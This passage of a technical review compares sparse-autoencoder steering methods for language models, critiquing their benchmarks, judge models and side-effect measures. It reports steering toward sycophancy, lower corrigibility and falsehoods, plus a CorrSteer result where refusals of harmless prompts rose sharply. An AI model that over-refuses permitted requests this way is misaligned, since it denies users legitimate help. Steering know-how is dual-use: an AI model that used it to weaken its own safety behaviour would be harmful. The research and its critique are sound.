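The other explanation is that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may give higher coherence ratings to text with names in it. Almost every text steered with −Mb at a scale of 100 contained a proper noun. One sample describes the film *Still Alice* as "based on the memoir of Alice Koda". It reads well, but the real film is based on a novel by Lisa Genova. The coherence criterion doesn't cover facts, so an invented name doesn't lower the rating.

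The sample texts for −Mb also resemble the ones for London. The −Mb texts include a film review and a story about a band's new video, shot in London, while the London texts at a scale of 100 are about actors, television and fashion. −Mb may push the model towards the style of arts and entertainment journalism, and this may have contributed to the collapse into fashion shows at higher scales, but there are too few samples to tell.

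A rise in coherence from 0.64 to 0.72 would increase the product by an eighth, even if the vector steered toward its topic no better. That is small compared with the 66% by which SAE-TS outscored CAA on the 2B model. On the 9B model the difference was 33%, so a similar rise there would account for more than a third of it. FGAA subtracts the same term, so this problem affects its comparison with CAA but probably not its comparison with SAE-TS.

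Someone could test the second explanation by replacing the names in steered texts with ordinary nouns and having the judge rate them again. Neither paper reports such a test.

### What happened to the model's abilities

Soo and colleagues did check general capabilities, though only on the 2B model. They used three measures:

- **Perplexity** on 100 web texts from the OpenWebText collection. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average loss, so higher values mean worse predictions. They averaged the results over the vectors for all nine topics.
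- **MMLU**, using the first five questions in each of its 57 subjects, or 285 questions in all.
- **MMLU-Pro**, a harder version with up to ten answer options, using the first ten questions in each category. With 14 categories, that makes 140 questions.

For the two exams, they used only the vectors for anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories, because of limited computing power.

All four methods followed a similar curve. Perplexity began to rise noticeably at a scale of about 40, although single-feature steering did more damage than the others even below that scale. Exam scores stayed close to normal up to a scale of about 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving recognisable answers.

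The best steering scores come from scales above 50. FGAA's best scale for love on the 2B model is 80, and SAE-TS's best scale for London is 100. Both are in the range where exam scores were falling steeply. A model steered this strongly can write a plausible sentence about London but has probably lost much of its ability to answer questions. The exam tests covered three other topics, so the size of the loss for love and London is unknown.

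Comparing the methods at equal scales also doesn't show which is the least harmful. An engineer needs to know how much ability the model loses for a given amount of steering towards the topic. If FGAA reached a behaviour score of 0.5 at a scale of 40 and CAA needed 80, FGAA would be less harmful at that score even if both methods reduced ability equally at every scale. Soo and colleagues measured both steering and ability for three topics but did not plot one against the other.

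The FGAA paper also reports that MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly at low scales for CAA, SAE-TS and single-feature steering, but not for FGAA. It compares the rise to the benefit that a little noise can bring, and takes the lack of a rise as a sign that FGAA is more precisely targeted. This inference seems weak. With 140 questions and an accuracy of 20%, for example, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a slight rise could be due to chance. A method that does nothing at low scales would also show no rise.

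### Tuning and testing on the same score

Soo and colleagues tuned FGAA on the same kind of test they later reported. They used scores on topics from the final test to choose n₁ for each topic, to decide to drop negative features and to settle how to normalise the target. The final test used larger samples, which reduces the influence of chance, but the settings could still work better with this prompt and judge than with others.

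SAE-TS, by contrast, had one hand-picked feature per topic and λ = 1 throughout. Trying eight candidate features per topic for SAE-TS too would have been fairer and might have narrowed the gap on praise. However, Chalnev and colleagues used the nine topics to compare SAE-TS with the pseudoinverse and rotation variants, so their choice of method also depended partly on the test.

Chalnev and colleagues chose each method's scale separately for each topic, using the same score they reported. This inflates all the scores a little, but it shouldn't favour any one method much. They report that SAE-TS stayed ahead on seven of nine topics over a wide range of scales, so its lead doesn't depend on one lucky choice of scale.

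Testing on a second prompt offers some protection against overfitting. Chalnev and colleagues repeated the 2B evaluation with the prompt "Surprisingly," and found qualitatively similar results. Soo and colleagues report no second prompt. They could have chosen the settings on one prompt and measured the scores on another.

### What nobody measured

The biggest gap in the evaluations concerns side effects, which the methods were supposed to reduce. Chalnev and colleagues measured feature effects for decoder vectors, such as those for months and weddings, but report no such measurement for the corrected vectors. It is therefore unknown whether the SAE-TS wedding vector changes fewer unwanted features than the plain decoder vector, or only makes the text mention weddings more often.

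The appendices don't fill this gap. Chalnev and colleagues built EffectVis, an interactive tool for looking up the effects of steering with a feature and finding which other features raise it, but it covers the original features, not the corrected vectors. Measuring the corrected vectors would take little computing. With as many rollouts per vector as for the decoder vectors, the four methods and nine topics would require about a million tokens in total, compared with 470 million for all the features in the SAE. Chalnev and colleagues have published their code.

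Such a comparison would have to measure how much other features change for the same increase in the wedding feature, because a vector that barely changes the text also barely changes any other feature.

The evaluations also don't fully test how the vectors affect unrelated requests. In practice, someone may want a model to be warmer in conversation and still write correct code. The topic scores come from open-ended prompts where any subject is acceptable. The exam questions are the only unrelated prompts in either evaluation, and they are scored for accuracy, not for whether a steered topic such as weddings appears in the answers.

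Both teams used only base models. Chalnev and colleagues give this as their reason for sticking to open-ended text and not studying features relevant to safety or capabilities. None of the nine topics involves refusing a request or telling the truth, for example. Soo and colleagues list sycophancy, honesty, bias and jailbreaks as future work.

Neither paper compares steering against prompting, even though a base model will usually stay on topic when its prompt is about a wedding. Later benchmarks do include prompting.

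Neither team reports human ratings. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) name Soo and colleagues among the researchers who rely on a language model as judge, and say that the reliability of such judges for measuring steering quality is still poorly established.

Two studies compared similar judge models with human raters, using different prompts and a three-point scale. Yang and colleagues cite the one by Wu and colleagues, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts from Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, and people's ratings with one another's at 0.57. For *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers rated 1,200 texts without knowing which method had produced them. They agreed reasonably well with their judge model on topic and fluency, but less well on whether the text followed the instruction.

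These results suggest that a judge model is about as good as a person at rating topic and fluency, but it may still prefer texts with proper nouns. Random errors in the ratings mostly cancel out over 100 or 256 texts. A consistent preference for proper nouns would not, and it would raise the scores of whichever method produced more of them.

Both evaluations also omit clamping. Clamping changes the activations less than plain addition does on tokens where the feature is already active, so it might keep the text readable at settings where plain addition makes it unreadable. The low scores for single-feature steering therefore don't show how well clamping would have done.

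## Do corrected vectors control more specifically than clamping one feature?

Chalnev et al. and Soo et al. compared their corrected vectors with CAA and with adding the decoder vector of one hand-picked feature. Neither team clamped a feature, so their results answer the question only indirectly. SAE-TS usually steered towards a topic better than adding the decoder vector did. Whether it would also beat clamping depends on how adding compares with clamping, and on whether the hand-picked features were good for steering.

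Several later studies of steering with SAE features tested neither SAE-TS nor FGAA. The closest thing to a replication is Soo and colleagues' rerun of SAE-TS, which reused the original approximators. Morise describes FGAA as a combination of SAE-TS and contrastive feature selection but uses a different method as the baseline. Liu and colleagues compare four ways of ranking features with CAA and leave out both corrected vectors. The evidence about clamping and feature choice therefore comes from studies that steered with plain decoder vectors, mostly on one benchmark.

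### AxBench

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025 to compare steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers, 10 and 20 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 20 and 31 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The concepts come from the public database Neuronpedia and are descriptions that language models wrote for SAE features, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

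For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary instructions, in up to 128 tokens each. GPT-4o-mini then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a combined score of 1.5, but any rating of 0 makes it 0. Five of the ten instructions are used to choose the steering strength for that concept from 14 options, and the other five are used to compute the score, so the strength isn't chosen on the same texts that determine the result.

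The instruction rating is the main addition to the behaviour × coherence score. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate it with two answers from Gemma 2 9B. When they steered the model towards China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 0 overall. When they steered it towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. That answer scored 1.5.

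AxBench penalises steering that stops the model from doing what the user asked. The SAE-TS test could not do this because its prompt was just "I think". But AxBench also rewards steering that adds the concept where it is irrelevant, such as a drinking warning in a French lesson, because the concept is supposed to appear in every answer. AxBench does not count off-target features.

The table gives the average scores from Wu and colleagues.

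| Method | How it works | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the model's internal states | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
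| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and to steer | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| CAA | Adds the difference between two averages | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE, adding | Adds one feature's decoder vector | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE, clamping | Clamps one feature | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

On AxBench, prompting came first and SAE features came close to last. CAA beat adding a decoder vector on average, as it did in both evaluations of the corrected vectors. SAE-TS scored 2.8 times as high as adding the decoder vector on Gemma 2 2B and 1.5 times as high on the 9B model. If those ratios carried over to AxBench, SAE-TS would score about 0.46 on the 2B model and 0.26 on the 9B model, above CAA and far below prompting. They may not carry over, because the two evaluations use different scoring methods.

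Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Morise steered Gemma 2 9B to ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as what caused it or what the alternatives are. A vector combining 100 SAE features did this more reliably than a prompt for five of the seven kinds of question.

The SAEs also had some handicaps in AxBench. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs from the base model. They also point out that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to be about particular tokens and miss broader ideas, which partly explains the low scores.

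### Is clamping any better than adding?

Clamping scored worse on AxBench, averaging 0.088 against 0.165. It scored lower at all four sites, though only narrowly at layer 31 of the 9B model. Wu and colleagues also tried a clamp that can raise a feature but never lower it, which scored 0.090.

A gap this large is odd. Clamping and plain addition are identical wherever the feature is inactive, so the two methods should score about the same when the strength is chosen for each concept. Wu and colleagues also noticed that, oddly, small clamp values changed the model's behaviour in much the same way as large ones.

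The formula in their appendix may explain both the low scores and the similar results for small and large targets. It computes the feature's current activation as w · h, omitting the encoder's constant term and threshold. On ordinary text, w · h can be far below zero. For feature 4888, which Mayne and colleagues examined, it must be around −86. A clamp based on that value would add about 86 more units of the decoder vector than intended, even for a target near zero, so small and large targets would have similar effects. The code may include the missing terms, though, in which case the low scores need another explanation.

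Jørgensen and Hansen provide a second comparison, which is less direct but uses a standard clamp that restores the reconstruction error. They clamped 100 randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia descriptions, and the results were largely consistent with the published AxBench scores for adding the decoder vector. Clamping and adding therefore seem to perform about equally well when both work as intended.

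Clamping probably would not have helped the single-feature baseline on London, because adding that feature's decoder vector to Gemma 2 2B scored almost nothing at any scale, and a clamp pushes in the same direction. Its effect on weddings is harder to predict, because there the decoder vector does make the model write about the topic. Clamping pushes less once the text is on topic, which might have narrowed SAE-TS's lead.

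### Input features and output features

The hand-picked features may also have been poor choices for steering. Wu and colleagues tried choosing features with labelled examples instead of descriptions, taking the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering did not improve (0.157, against 0.165 before), so a feature can detect a concept well without being useful for producing it.

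Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by separating input features, which respond to patterns in the input text, from output features, which change the model's output in a way people can understand. They score each feature for both roles. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most when it is applied directly to the model's output, skipping the remaining layers.

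The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on one of those 20 tokens. For the output score, they push the feature hard while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at which token comes next. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the push minus P without it. A score near 1 means that the push makes the model almost certain to write one of the expected words.

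A feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The month feature that produces the digits of years behaves the same way. By contrast, steering with a layer 22 feature for "hair", which had an output score of 0.81, made the model write about a girl with messy hair.

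Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both.

This matters for SAE-TS and FGAA because all their tests steered at layer 12, a little under halfway through the 2B model's 26 layers and less than a third of the way through the 9B model's 42. Few features at that layer are likely to be good output features, so the decoder-vector baseline was probably weak partly because of this choice of layer. Depth can't fully explain the weakness, since the baseline did better on the 9B model, where layer 12 is relatively earlier.

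Arad and colleagues then dropped features with low output scores and ran AxBench on the 9B model.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The nearly threefold improvement they report compares the bottom row with the published scores. Compared with their own run without a filter, the gain is 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The rest came from changes unrelated to feature selection. They sampled new instructions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, and they suggest either could be responsible. They also scaled the steering strength to the activation of the strongest feature at the time.

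Each AxBench concept comes with its own feature, so filtering out a feature also drops its concept. The filtered score is therefore an average over only the concepts that the SAE steers well, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. An engineer whose concept fails the filter learns that its feature won't work but gets no replacement.

### Choosing features with labelled data

In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench, in which they clamped features on Gemma 2 9B and came close to LoRA. Instead of trusting descriptions by a language model, they matched features to tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on a post about baseball:

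1. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which each feature fires.
2. They treated a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post has a given tag. They scored the predictions with a version of F1, a measure that is high only if a feature fires on most posts with the tag and on few others. Their version corrects for how common the tag is.
3. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

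For each pair, they tried 20 evenly spaced clamp values on 20 instructions. They repeatedly chose the best value on 15 instructions and scored it on the other five. On several forums, the average matched the AxBench LoRA score of about 0.6. Prompting still did better.

They say they chose a separate strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues say they also chose a strength for each concept in AxBench. The two methods differ in that the newer one used 15 instructions to choose each strength, instead of AxBench's five, and searched a finer grid.

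Easier concepts explain part of the gain. Prompting also improved when the concepts were tags, possibly because the model understands "baseball" more easily than a description of some pattern in tokens. But better features also contributed. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original Neuronpedia descriptions, their selected features still steered better than random ones, even without the output score, which helped only modestly. As in the study by Arad and colleagues, though, the average covers only concepts for which the SAE has a well-matched feature.

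The judge, GPT-4o, may also have undercounted successes. When steered towards ornithology and asked about Walt Disney, the model described him as a plain, awkward bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. GPT-4o rated the concept as absent, so the answer scored 0.

The rebuttal has two limits. The same procedure largely failed on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend clamping for real products because they regard it as "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is useful in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

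### Do features that people can interpret steer better?

An engineer who uses SAE-TS picks the target feature by its description, assuming that a clearly described feature will be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), covering five designs and six levels of sparsity.

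To test interpretability, a language model described a feature from examples and then predicted which new texts would activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. The steering score came from applying the AxBench procedure to 100 features from each SAE. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that of two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time.

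The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared among SAEs with 520 or more. These results compare whole SAEs, so they aren't direct evidence about which feature to choose within one.

For that choice, Wang and colleagues propose a measure that ignores descriptions altogether. They push a feature and record how much the model's confidence in its next token changes, where confidence depends on the average log-probability of the k likeliest tokens:

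C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p

The sum runs over those k tokens, and a lower C_k means the model is more confident. Features that change C_k a lot, in either direction, are the candidates for steering. Features selected this way scored 52.5% higher on AxBench than features selected by output score, averaged over the three models. Among the features selected by change in C_k, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

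The measure finds features that affect the output, and the AxBench score then measures whether the effect matches the description. The measure still doesn't help someone who needs a particular concept whose feature barely changes the model's output.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar view of feature choice by using many features at once. They added the decoder vectors of the features that differed most between wanted and unwanted texts. In Gemma 2 2B, this beat CAA by about 4 percentage points at steering sentiment and 3 at reducing toxic text, but lost narrowly on a third task. In Llama 2 7B, it beat CAA on all three tasks, including by about 15 points on sentiment and 13 on toxicity. Uncorrected decoder vectors can therefore beat CAA if the engineer picks enough good ones, even though a single one lost to it on AxBench.

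### A better vector or a better feature?

The best evidence for the corrected vector comes from Soo and colleagues, who compared SAE-TS with a baseline that added the decoder vector of the same feature. The average score with SAE-TS was 2.6 times as high as the baseline's on the 2B model and 1.5 times as high on the 9B model. Both methods used the same feature in each comparison, so the vector must account for the difference.

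A badly chosen feature could still inflate that difference, because it hurts the baseline more than SAE-TS. If a feature is good at detecting a concept but bad at producing it, its decoder vector fails, while SAE-TS searches for another direction that produces the concept. Swapping in a good output feature would then help the baseline more than SAE-TS. The results for the 2B model partly fit this. The correction helped most on London, where the decoder vector had failed completely, and not at all on praise, where the decoder vector already scored highest. The wedding results don't fit, since the decoder vector worked fairly well there and SAE-TS still doubled its score.

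Choosing better features raised AxBench scores by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9 in the study by Arad and colleagues, and correcting the vector raised the behaviour × coherence score by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. These ranges come from different tests and layers, so they don't show that correction helps more than feature choice. They suggest that feature choice could account for a good part of corrected vectors' lead over single-feature steering, particularly on the 9B model, where that lead is smaller.

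For an engineer with a fixed goal, however, the better remedy depends on which features the SAE has. Selecting features by output score or by change in confidence shows which concepts an SAE can steer, but it can't help someone who needs to steer toward London when the only London feature is a poor output feature. In that case, the corrected vector worked. If several features fit the goal, as with praise, trying a few of them may be simpler than fitting an approximator on 50,000 vectors.

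Corrected vectors therefore probably steer towards a given topic better than clamping the same feature, at least in Gemma 2 2B. It is still unclear whether they steer more specifically, because neither test counts off-target features.

A researcher could test the effect of feature choice by comparing adding, clamping and SAE-TS on several candidate features for each of the nine topics. Arad and colleagues compute a feature's output score in about six seconds. If feature choice is the main problem, SAE-TS's lead should shrink among features with high output scores.

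The same experiment could combine the two ideas, since clamping sets how strongly to steer each token and SAE-TS sets the direction. An engineer could measure how active the wedding feature already is and add the corrected vector only to the extent that the feature falls short of its target. Neither Chalnev and colleagues nor Soo and colleagues tried this. Both added their vectors at full strength on every token, even where the model was already writing about the topic.

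## What other methods use features to keep a steering vector on target?

SAE-TS and FGAA both rely on the effect approximator, which takes a lot of computing to fit. Other SAE-based methods skip that step. Most of them compare texts that show a behaviour with texts that don't, as FGAA does, to decide which features go into the vector. Their treatment of the remaining features ranges from turning them down a little to making it impossible for the vector to contain them.

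### Cleaning a contrastive vector

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to drown out the accidental differences that end up in a CAA vector. Their method, SDCV, has four steps:

1. Encode the model's state at the last token of every wanted and unwanted text.
2. Score each feature by how cleanly it separates the two sets: s = |ā⁺ − ā⁻| / (σ₊² + σ₋²). Here ā⁺ and ā⁻ are the feature's average activations on the two sets, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances.
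3. Multiply the activations of the k best features by a factor m, leave all the others alone, and rebuild each state from the result, with the reconstruction error added back.
4. Compute a steering vector from the rebuilt states, either by subtracting averages as in CAA or by training a linear classifier (a "probe") and using its weights.

With subtraction, the new vector has a simple form. Rebuilding changes only the chosen features, so

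v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (ā⁺_j − ā⁻_j) d_j

where the sum runs over those k features and v is the ordinary CAA vector. All of v is still in there. If a wanted and an unwanted feature contributed equally to v, and m is 20, the unwanted one now contributes a twentieth as much as the wanted one. This is dilution, and it works only if the score picks the right features. An accident that reliably separates the two sets, like the word "and" in FGAA's love examples, would get amplified too.

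Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts with 50 prompts each and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the answers. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers with the wanted behaviour.

| Concept | Llama 3.1 8B, CAA | Llama 3.1 8B, SDCV | Gemma 2 2B, CAA | Gemma 2 2B, SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
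| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

They report improvements of 4 to 16 points, but their table shows only 2 for corrigibility in Llama. In Gemma, the changes range from −2 to 4 points. With 50 prompts, a single answer changes the score by 2 points. They also tried 35 combinations of k and m on Llama and mention no separate prompts for choosing among them, so some of the gain is probably luck. A control experiment in which they amplified features outside the top k is better evidence for SDCV. Success mostly fell as they amplified those features more strongly, although in some cases it did not fall.

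Steering Target Atoms (STA), by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, removes features instead of diluting them. It starts from questions that each have a safe and an unsafe answer. For every feature it computes Δa, the difference in average activation between safe and unsafe answers, and Δf, the difference in the share of answers on which the feature fires at all. A feature stays only if both differences are above a threshold, and the vector is

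v = Σ Δa_j d_j + b_dec

summed over the features that stay. The frequency condition should catch features that fire very strongly on a handful of answers and so have a large Δa by accident. It is a loose filter, however. In the main experiment each threshold sits 35% of the way down its ranking, which could leave thousands of features in the vector. The printed formula also adds b_dec, the SAE's decoder constant. When one rebuilt state is subtracted from another that constant cancels, so adding it back gives every STA vector the same extra component, whatever the behaviour.

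Wang and colleagues mainly tested safety, measured by whether the model resisted jailbreaks and avoided continuing innocuous prompts with toxic text. They gave the CAA and STA vectors the same length. They also tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, to look for side effects.

| Model | Safe answers: unsteered | CAA | STA | Maths: unsteered | CAA | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
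| Gemma 2 9B, base | 60.0% | 79.9% | 83.5% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 83.9% | 95.1% | 97.6% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 39.4% |

STA scores 1.5 to 3.6 points higher than CAA on safety and 3.5 to 5 points lower on maths, while MMLU scores barely differ. Wang and colleagues call the side effects minor, but they base this on an average of MMLU, GSM8K and a fluency score of about 4 to 5, which shrinks a drop in maths to a third of its size. The comparison also doesn't show which method is more precise, because a CAA vector with a somewhat larger scale might have matched STA's safety, with an unknown loss in maths.

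### Training a vector inside a few features

*SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps unwanted features out of its steering vector by letting training adjust only a short list of features. To build the list, it first ranks features by their F-statistic, the variance between the two classes of text divided by the variance within them, and keeps the top 128. It then trains 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the data, averages their weights, and cuts the list to the smallest number of features that best separates the classes.

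What remains is to learn how much of each feature to add. Write z for the feature activations of an unwanted text, v for the list of changes, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the average activations of wanted and unwanted texts. Training minimises

L = ‖z + v − μ⁺‖² − ‖z + v − μ⁻‖² + L_LM + β‖v‖₁

The first two terms reward moving towards the wanted average and away from the unwanted one. L_LM is a language-modelling loss that rises when the text gets worse, and the last term favours small changes.

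Expanding the squares in the first two terms cancels the quadratic parts and leaves −2v · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) plus a constant. These terms therefore push v along the difference of averages, the direction CAA would use inside the chosen features, however large v already is. The penalty β‖v‖₁ doesn't limit v's size either, because it also grows linearly. With the weights that He and colleagues chose, it outweighs the push only for features whose averages differ by less than 0.005. Only the language-modelling loss can keep the vector at a sensible size or turn it away from the difference of averages.

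Their experiments fit this. The table sorts outputs from Llama 3.1 8B into three groups. The first four rows come from film reviews like those used in training, and the rest come from datasets not used in training.

| Test | Version | Shows the target | Keeps its original character | Disordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Unsteered | 12.3% | 79.2% | 8.5% |
| | Without training | 13.7% | 73.9% | 12.4% |
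| | Trained without L_LM | 28.6% | 28.1% | 43.3% |
| | Full method | 63.2% | 23.5% | 13.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Unsteered | 20.2% | 63.1% | 16.7% |
| | Full method | 37.8% | 33.5% | 28.7% |
| TruthfulQA (steering towards falsehoods) | Unsteered | 32.4% | 57.8% | 9.8% |
| | Full method | 48.9% | 9.8% | 41.3% |

Without the language-modelling loss, 43% of the outputs were incoherent, repetitive or off the task. The full method does much better on data like its training data, but the benefit shrinks on new data. On TruthfulQA it produced 16.5 points more falsehoods and 31.5 points more disorder. The untrained vector failed almost completely, which is strange because other methods steer reasonably well with untrained differences of feature activations. He and colleagues normalise the starting vector, so it may have been too weak.

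SAE-SSV had the highest success rate on all three tasks (sentiment, political leaning and falsehood) in all three models, ahead of the next-best method by 3 to 18 points. Its vocabulary and word choice also stayed closer to the unsteered model's than CAA's did. Those two measurements detect repetition, but would not detect fluent text about the wrong subject.

He et al. trained the sentiment vector on 10,000 synthetic film reviews, and its largest entry by magnitude is −6.76, on a feature for negative feelings about film characters. The third largest is 2.79, on achievements in the entertainment industry, and the fourth is 2.32, on punctuation. An engineer who wants a cheerful customer-service model might get one that talks about films. Negative entries hurt FGAA but seem to work here, perhaps because training starts from negative reviews, in which the negative features are already active.

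### Choosing features by correct answers

Contrasting texts show which features go with a behaviour in something the model reads. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, look at what the model writes. It answers up to 4,000 questions while an SAE at each layer records the feature activations on the generated tokens, and for each feature they compute the correlation with success:

r_i = Cov(z_i, y) / √(Var(z_i) · Var(y))

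Here z_i is the feature's highest activation during an answer, and y is whether the answer was right. In the main version, they take the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer except the first. They multiply each feature's decoder vector by its average activation on correct answers and add the result from the end of the prompt onwards. The steering scale therefore comes from the feature's ordinary range, unlike many clamp values. In a pruned version, they test each feature alone on held-out questions and drop those that don't help.

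On Gemma 2 2B, the main version raised MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%, compared with 55.8% for fine-tuning on the same questions. It also raised refusals of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark from 46.6% to 73.8%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.4% to 40.3% and varied widely between runs. Cho and colleagues say that a fixed steering vector works poorly for reasoning because different steps need different features.

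Much of the MMLU gain seems to come from getting the model to answer in the right format. Gemma 2 2B often fails to reply with one of the four letters. When Cho and colleagues forced the unsteered model to choose a letter, it scored 55.4%, compared with 56.3% for steering in the same run. They dispute this explanation because steering without the formatting features kept 89% of the gain, but the remaining features could also help the model stick to the format.

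They also introduce a side-effect ratio:

SER = (answers that went from right to wrong) / (all answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right)

These are the MMLU figures, averaged over five runs where they come from CorrSteer:

| Method | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrSteer, one feature in total | 50 | 175 | 0.25 |
| CorrSteer, one feature per layer | 182 | 697 | 0.21 |
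| CorrSteer, pruned | 131 | 570 | 0.19 |
| CAA | 186 | 515 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,108 | 1,616 | 0.41 |

Fine-tuning and the main version of CorrSteer had similar net gains in correct answers (508 and 515), but fine-tuning turned six times as many correct answers wrong. That difference matters when a model needs to stay predictable. The side effect ratio (SER), the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong, is a flawed measure of side effects because it can be better for a method that breaks more answers. Steering with one feature in total broke only 50 answers and steering with one per layer broke 182, but the per-layer version has the better SER because it also repaired more. If N answers change, the net gain is N(1 − 2·SER), so SER partly measures how well the steering worked.

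It also counts only answers whose correctness flipped on the benchmark that the features came from, so it leaves out switches from one wrong answer to another and anything the model does outside that benchmark. HarmBench is the extreme case. All its requests are harmful, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score a perfect 0.

Cho and colleagues showed that this matters in a separate test. They varied the steering strength and also measured refusals on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous (for instance, a question about killing a computer process).

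| Strength | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 (the default) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Cho and colleagues found that, at the default strength, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14 points and refusals of harmless ones by 19.5. This is evidence against their conclusion that the gain is "targeted safety improvement, not indiscriminate refusal". MMLU would not have revealed the problem, because scores hardly changed until the model collapsed.

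### Why the choice of features is fragile

All of these methods use some statistic to find the right features, and different statistics pick different features. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of ranking features: by difference in average activation, by difference in how often the feature fires, by both together (the STA rule), and by mutual information, which measures how much information a feature's activation gives about the behaviour. Their finding that partly random sets of features can beat the top-ranked ones was discussed earlier with FGAA. The table gives the success rates for steering sentiment, with CAA for comparison. The figures in brackets include Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), their proposed fix.

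| Ranking | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 59.7% (62.7%) | 46.9% (47.5%) |
| Firing frequency | 47.4% (48.7%) | 47.6% (48.4%) |
| Both (STA) | 45.1% (47.3%) | 50.0% (50.5%) |
| Mutual information | 65.6% (66.9%) | 44.4% (46.4%) |
| No SAE (CAA) | 45.0% | 42.5% |

Mutual information is the best ranking in Llama and the worst in Gemma, and the reverse is true of STA. An engineer with a new model has to try the rankings to find out which to use. The choice of ranking changes success by up to 20 points, while the repair adds 0.5 to 3.

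Using more features doesn't work either. When Liu and colleagues used ten times as many to reduce toxic text in Gemma 2 2B, success fell by 1.4 to 3.3 points under all four feature rankings, so the lower-ranked features evidently do some harm.

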